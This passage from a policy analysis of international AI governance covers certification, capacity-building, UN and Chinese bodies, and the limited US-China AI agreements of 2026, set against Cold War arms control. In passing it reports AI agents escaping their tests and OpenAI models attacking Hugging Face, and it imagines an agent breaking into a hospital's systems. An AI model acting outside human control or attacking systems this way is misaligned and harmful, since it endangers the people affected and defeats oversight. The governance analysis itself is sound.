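Trager and colleagues anticipate two objections. A government might use the monitoring to obtain technology from another country's laboratories, which is one reason to leave companies to their national regulators. Members might also use certification for political ends, for example by refusing it to a rival that met the standards. The remedy would be a board that included experts, civil society and countries with and without frontier developers, though this might not be enough because a board of governments is still political.

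A harder problem is that the penalty is weakest against the countries that matter most. Mexico needed access to the American market, but the United States could probably do without a certificate more easily than its partners could do without its models. Excluding China would be almost as difficult for the many companies that depend on its open models. It would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can download those models without going through customs, and a manufacturer may not know which model helped design a part.

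AI also lacks the experience that makes aviation standards credible. Aviation investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators have had decades to turn the lessons into rules. Trager and colleagues accept that certification has to wait for a consensus on minimum standards. The network's eight areas of agreement are a start, but they cover how to test soundly rather than how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could use them to judge whether a country's testers were competent, but the testers would still have no agreed risk limit to apply.

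Finally, certification could penalize countries for being poor. The World Internet Conference complains that rich countries dominate rule-making, which raises compliance costs for latecomers. A country with no frontier developers and a weak regulator poses little danger to others, but it might lose access to markets for ordinary software that uses AI. The proposal is more promising for products such as medical software than for restraining the leading developers, because both sides want trade in such products and partners already accept some of each other's certificates.

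### Help for governments with less capacity

Poorer governments want help more than certificates. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

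The two priorities would coincide if the help went to regulators, but "capacity-building" often refers to other kinds of aid. The AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state and technology executives, first met in July 2026 and chose to focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Internet access may benefit them greatly, but it won't give their governments staff who can test AI models. A donor could spend heavily on AI in a country without increasing its governance capacity.

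Some help does reach regulators. Britain and Singapore have made their testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, publicly available, so a new institute doesn't have to write its own. Kenya's staff gained practice by taking part in the joint tests, and their participation improved the tests, since models often perform worse in languages such as Swahili. *AI Safety Institutes* recommends lending experts to countries that have too few.

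The World Internet Conference considers short-term support unsustainable for the least developed regions and wants permanent programmes like those of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. That seems right, because a short course doesn't pay the salary of the official who took it, and companies can hire away anyone who becomes good at the job. Regional institutions may be more practical. The Atlantic Council cites the Smart Africa AI Council and argues that strengthening regions could be more valuable than setting up isolated national institutes. If twenty countries could each afford one evaluator, they would get more from them as a shared team than working alone.

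Working together might build trust as well as skill. AI Safety Asia (2026) argues that joint testing creates the relationships that let regulators "pick up the phone" in a crisis and compare what they see before a dispute escalates. The group organises such cooperation, so it has an interest in making this claim, and nobody has measured how much officials trusted one another before and after a joint test. The idea is still plausible, because an official who has spent weeks finding errors in a foreign colleague's code will have a fair sense of whether to believe that colleague's warning.

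### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

Most governments don't belong to the institute network, so they rely on wider bodies. The United Nations has created two, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has 40 members. It presented its first report at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where all 193 member states could take part.

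The panel is meant to give governments a common account of the evidence. This could help even countries that distrust each other cooperate, because they would at least be arguing from the same facts. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. The report attributes the divide between countries partly to differences in their ability to govern AI, as well as in their access to it.

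The Dialogue has achieved less so far. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among experts, several of whom thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract. The United States sent working-level officials, who stressed growth and adoption. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the new chairs use the panel's findings to structure that meeting, which might make it more concrete.

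China has meanwhile set up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports that the United Nations Secretary-General attended. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

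Beijing presents the organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI capabilities. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion were sceptical. They noted that it had no Western members and saw more display than firm commitments, and some thought China had so far done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models. Open models help a country use AI, but they don't help its government regulate AI and may make regulation harder. However, the organisation is only months old, and the institute network had no binding commitments at that age and still has none.

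Several of the experts worried that the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, would split AI governance into two camps, but the memberships don't yet divide that neatly. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. Brazil also signed the agreement, a month after taking part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country. Governments like these appear to be collecting offers from both sides, as one would expect if they care more about access to technology than about choosing a camp.

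Kerry and colleagues welcome having many overlapping bodies, because some can fail without bringing down the rest, and governments can see which ones work. Keeping up with many bodies is easier for a government with a large staff. A ministry with three AI specialists can't follow the United Nations, the Shanghai organisation and a regional council while also building a regulator at home, so responding to offers of help may use up some of the capacity the help is supposed to create.

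Separate testing methods would do more lasting damage than separate meetings. In July 2026, the same month as the institute network's guide, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The two efforts could still converge, since both deal largely with technical questions. If they don't, countries that learned their methods from different sides may get different results and have no shared code or weekly meeting to help them find out why. Each could then mistake the other's honest results for incompetence or bad faith.

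## The record of cooperation between the United States and China

The United States and China are the hardest test of the claim about trust, because they dominate AI development and each treats the other as its main competitor. Since 2023 they have endorsed several statements about AI, opened a dialogue and promised to set up a channel for serious incidents, which suggests that not every kind of cooperation requires international trust. But they haven't agreed to limit what their companies develop, and distrust is only one possible reason.

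### What they have agreed

In November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in endorsing a declaration at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on the risks, but the declaration set no rules for them to follow.

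American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. Nuclear decisions don't seem to have come up, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese news report. Six months later, in Lima, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden, who was about to leave office, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before.

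Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call the Lima promise shallow, because neither government had said it wanted to let AI launch its missiles. Neither country needed an AI regulator to keep the promise, and nobody could check whether they were keeping it without access to some of their most secret systems.

The next agreements took almost two years, during which Donald Trump returned to office and escalated a trade war with China. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI. By mid-September there had been little progress, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two countries' economic teams created the dialogue and held its first session between 20 and 23 September, with Treasury Secretary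 Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with eight announced results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents as the seventh. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

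Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. In mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent was a little more specific about the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

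| When and where | What the two countries agreed | What it requires of them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should work together on the risks | Nothing specific |
| November 2024, Lima | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Keeping people in control, with no way for the other side to check |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Another session in November, and a channel with no public start date |
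| November 2026, Shenzhen | In the American account, human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and future "joint guardrails" | Unclear, because no written text covers either |

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua did not report any agreement on military AI.

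The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

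Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the day of the meeting in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington, announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details about their content or timing.

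The Chinese and American accounts don't contradict each other. Xi may have accepted the military commitment in conversation and seen no reason to publish it, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a specific promise. Either way, neither government has a text to cite if it suspects a violation. An official who complained about Chinese military AI today could cite only an American's television interview, whereas American officials who complained about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk could cite a treaty that restricted where such radars could be built.

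The reported commitment is also vague. If an officer had ten minutes to approve a computer-generated list of 100 targets, that would leave six seconds for each, and a government could still say that a person was involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

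There was little sign of further progress on AI in early December. The two militaries were still working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they had promised in September. That work had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

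### Why they have stopped there

Officials and analysts explain the limits of this cooperation in four main ways. The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | What the two governments should do if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of trust | Avoid promises they can't check, at least where cheating would pay | They refuse a limit that both could check |
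| Different fears | Cooperate on dangers that both take seriously | They share a fear but still don't cooperate on it |
| Desire to win | Accept nothing that would slow their own progress | One accepts a limit that costs it ground |
| Lack of rules at home | Make promises about officials and soldiers, but not about companies | They make firm promises about companies without any domestic law |

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, gave the clearest statement of the distrust explanation in a September interview with Fox News. He said China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to verify whether China kept its word. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said.

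The second half of that sentence is too strong, since inspectors could at least count the chips in data centres if governments let them in. Distrust also doesn't fully explain the record. The promises about nuclear weapons and military AI are among the hardest to check, so a government that cared mainly about checking should have avoided them. It probably helped that both promises were vague or required little, and that either side could stop complying as soon as it suspected the other. Distrust may therefore be a better explanation for how little the agreements require than for why they exist.

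Distrust also affects how each side interprets the other's proposals. When news of a planned AI dialogue emerged in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for cooperation with China to slow AI development worldwide, but also for continued limits on China's chip purchases. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". But Beijing had reason to object even if it trusted Amodei, because he said openly that he wanted to slow China down.

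Governments can try to reduce such suspicion, but statements alone are weak evidence of their intentions. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips in other countries. Chinese officials would probably give the chip rule more weight than Colby's statement.

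*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that the United States and China have different fears about AI. Many American AI executives worry that AI systems will soon improve themselves so quickly that people lose control. Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but they have less computing power and think such rapid improvement is a long way off. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers largely agree, so they have little reason to accept a slowdown. They worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that discuss Taiwan or Tiananmen Square in politically unacceptable ways, and people who become psychologically dependent on chatbots.

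Chan sees two exceptions, and both became more prominent in 2026. One is cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced a model with much greater hacking abilities, and an American security firm later used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, the messaging service most of China uses. The other is AI that acts outside human control. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Chinese state media covered the attack widely, and Xi spoke of the risk of "loss of control" the same month.

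The September agreement fits Chan's explanation well. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. Both governments have reason to fear these dangers. But they also fear each other's AI weapons, and a shared fear of cyberattacks is an awkward basis for cooperation when each side wants to keep its own ability to carry them out.

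Trump has often cited the desire to win as a reason to avoid limits on AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced joint guardrails. In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has similarly described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

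It's hard to tell whether Trump would accept limits if he were certain that China would follow them too. He warns that regulation would let China overtake the United States, which is much less likely if the same rules bind China. But he also says that rules could "stifle" a technology he considers almost completely good, and Chinese compliance wouldn't remove that objection.

A larger lead might not make the United States more willing to slow down. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If the United States were eight months ahead and needed to stay at least six months ahead, it could slow down by two months. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large the lead had to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind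 American ones, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian blames anxiety about losing, which leads people to treat China's ambitions as achievements. Qian's evidence comes partly from conversations on a single trip. But if the required lead grows whenever the actual lead does, the United States will never feel able to slow down.

The last explanation concerns what each government requires of its own companies. Shortly before the September summit, a social media account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its AI companies. The demand is convenient for Beijing, but we would also expect it if the credibility claim is right. The June executive order on AI relied on voluntary cooperation, so an American president could promise little on the companies' behalf.

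China is better placed in one respect, because developers must register most new public-facing models and pass government tests before releasing them. The tests mainly concern political and social risks, so China would have to extend them to cover the dangers discussed in the dialogue. Both countries lack rules for these dangers, and the American government has chosen not to write many, which reflects a lack of political will more than a lack of capacity.

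So far, the two governments have made promises about presidents, officials and soldiers, but not about companies. Either a lack of domestic rules or a desire to win the AI race would explain this. The incident channel will still depend on what companies report. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers on a Friday and the company that built it didn't tell its government until Monday, the channel would be useless over the weekend.

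The United States and China have cooperated a little without much trust, which is enough to disprove the claim that cooperation always requires it. But this one case can't show how much more they would cooperate if they trusted each other more, because too many things changed at once in 2026. The presidents met repeatedly, AI agents escaped from their tests, and the Chinese government began to take loss of control more seriously. Any of these could have led to the September agreement.

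### The case for starting with incidents

Several advocates of cooperation think it can begin before the United States and China trust each other. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but is unnecessary for now. In her view, the presidents need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would make further work politically easier. Chan wants each side to begin by recognising how the other sees the risks.

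In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, ranks incident warnings and crisis communication as the most feasible options. Next come common standards, such as a shared definition of a reportable incident or a method for testing whether an AI agent can escape from a secure environment. A third possibility is to control who can use the most capable models, for example by requiring identity checks. Reddy thinks limits on development are unlikely because each country believes it must not lose the race.

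Controls on access would be difficult for China, which has won users around the world by letting anyone download its models. But Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones, according to The Indian Express. Doing so for safety reasons would be a much more convincing signal than another statement about human control, because China would be giving up some of its influence abroad.

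Incident warnings are easier to agree on because both sides lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. For example, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War in June 1967. President Lyndon Johnson then used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell Soviet leaders that the American planes flying towards the area were going to help the ship.

But a message is of limited use if the other side won't believe it. Suppose an American AI system damages a Chinese power grid, and Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the damage was deliberate. If Washington would claim an accident in either case, its message won't change Beijing's estimate. If Washington also sends technical records that it could convincingly fake only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 9 percent. The channel will therefore work better if the two sides agree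 in advance on what evidence to send.

A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular talks before a crisis occurs. The two governments have little habit of such talks so far, since more than two years passed between their first formal talks on AI and the first session of the new dialogue.

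*What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, a December commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that each task the two countries complete together, such as testing the safety of models or fighting cybercrime, would add to mutual trust. AI Safety Asia makes much the same case for joint testing. The two countries have yet to complete such a task in public, and the commentary says that Washington must show respect for China's interests and system before such work can begin.

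### How American and Soviet negotiators began

David Sacks's remark alludes to "trust, but verify", the Russian proverb that President Ronald Reagan liked to quote to Soviet leaders. The history of arms control nearly reversed the proverb's order, with verification coming before trust.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, which slow messages had made more dangerous. Two months later they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect most such tests with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

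The first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972. Each side checked the other's missiles mainly by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US Senate didn't approve that treaty until 1990, after American and Soviet scientists had worked together on ways to measure the explosions. Regular inspections inside each other's territory began only after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had already changed what many Americans thought of the Soviet Union.

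The United States and the Soviet Union therefore started with communication, then agreed to limits that each could check on its own, and much later accepted inspections that required the other's consent. Trust grew mostly towards the end. Sacks is right that AI is harder to verify in one important way, because a satellite can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing. But the United States also had little trust in the Soviet Union when the two countries signed agreements in 1963 and 1972.

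By this comparison, the United States and China are roughly where the United States and the Soviet Union were in June 1963. They have agreed to set up a hotline but have no equivalent of the test ban, a narrow limit that each side could check without the other's permission. A limit on the size of new data centres might come closest, since large ones are hard to hide during construction. But at the press conference where Trump announced joint guardrails, he also urged American communities not to turn data centres away.
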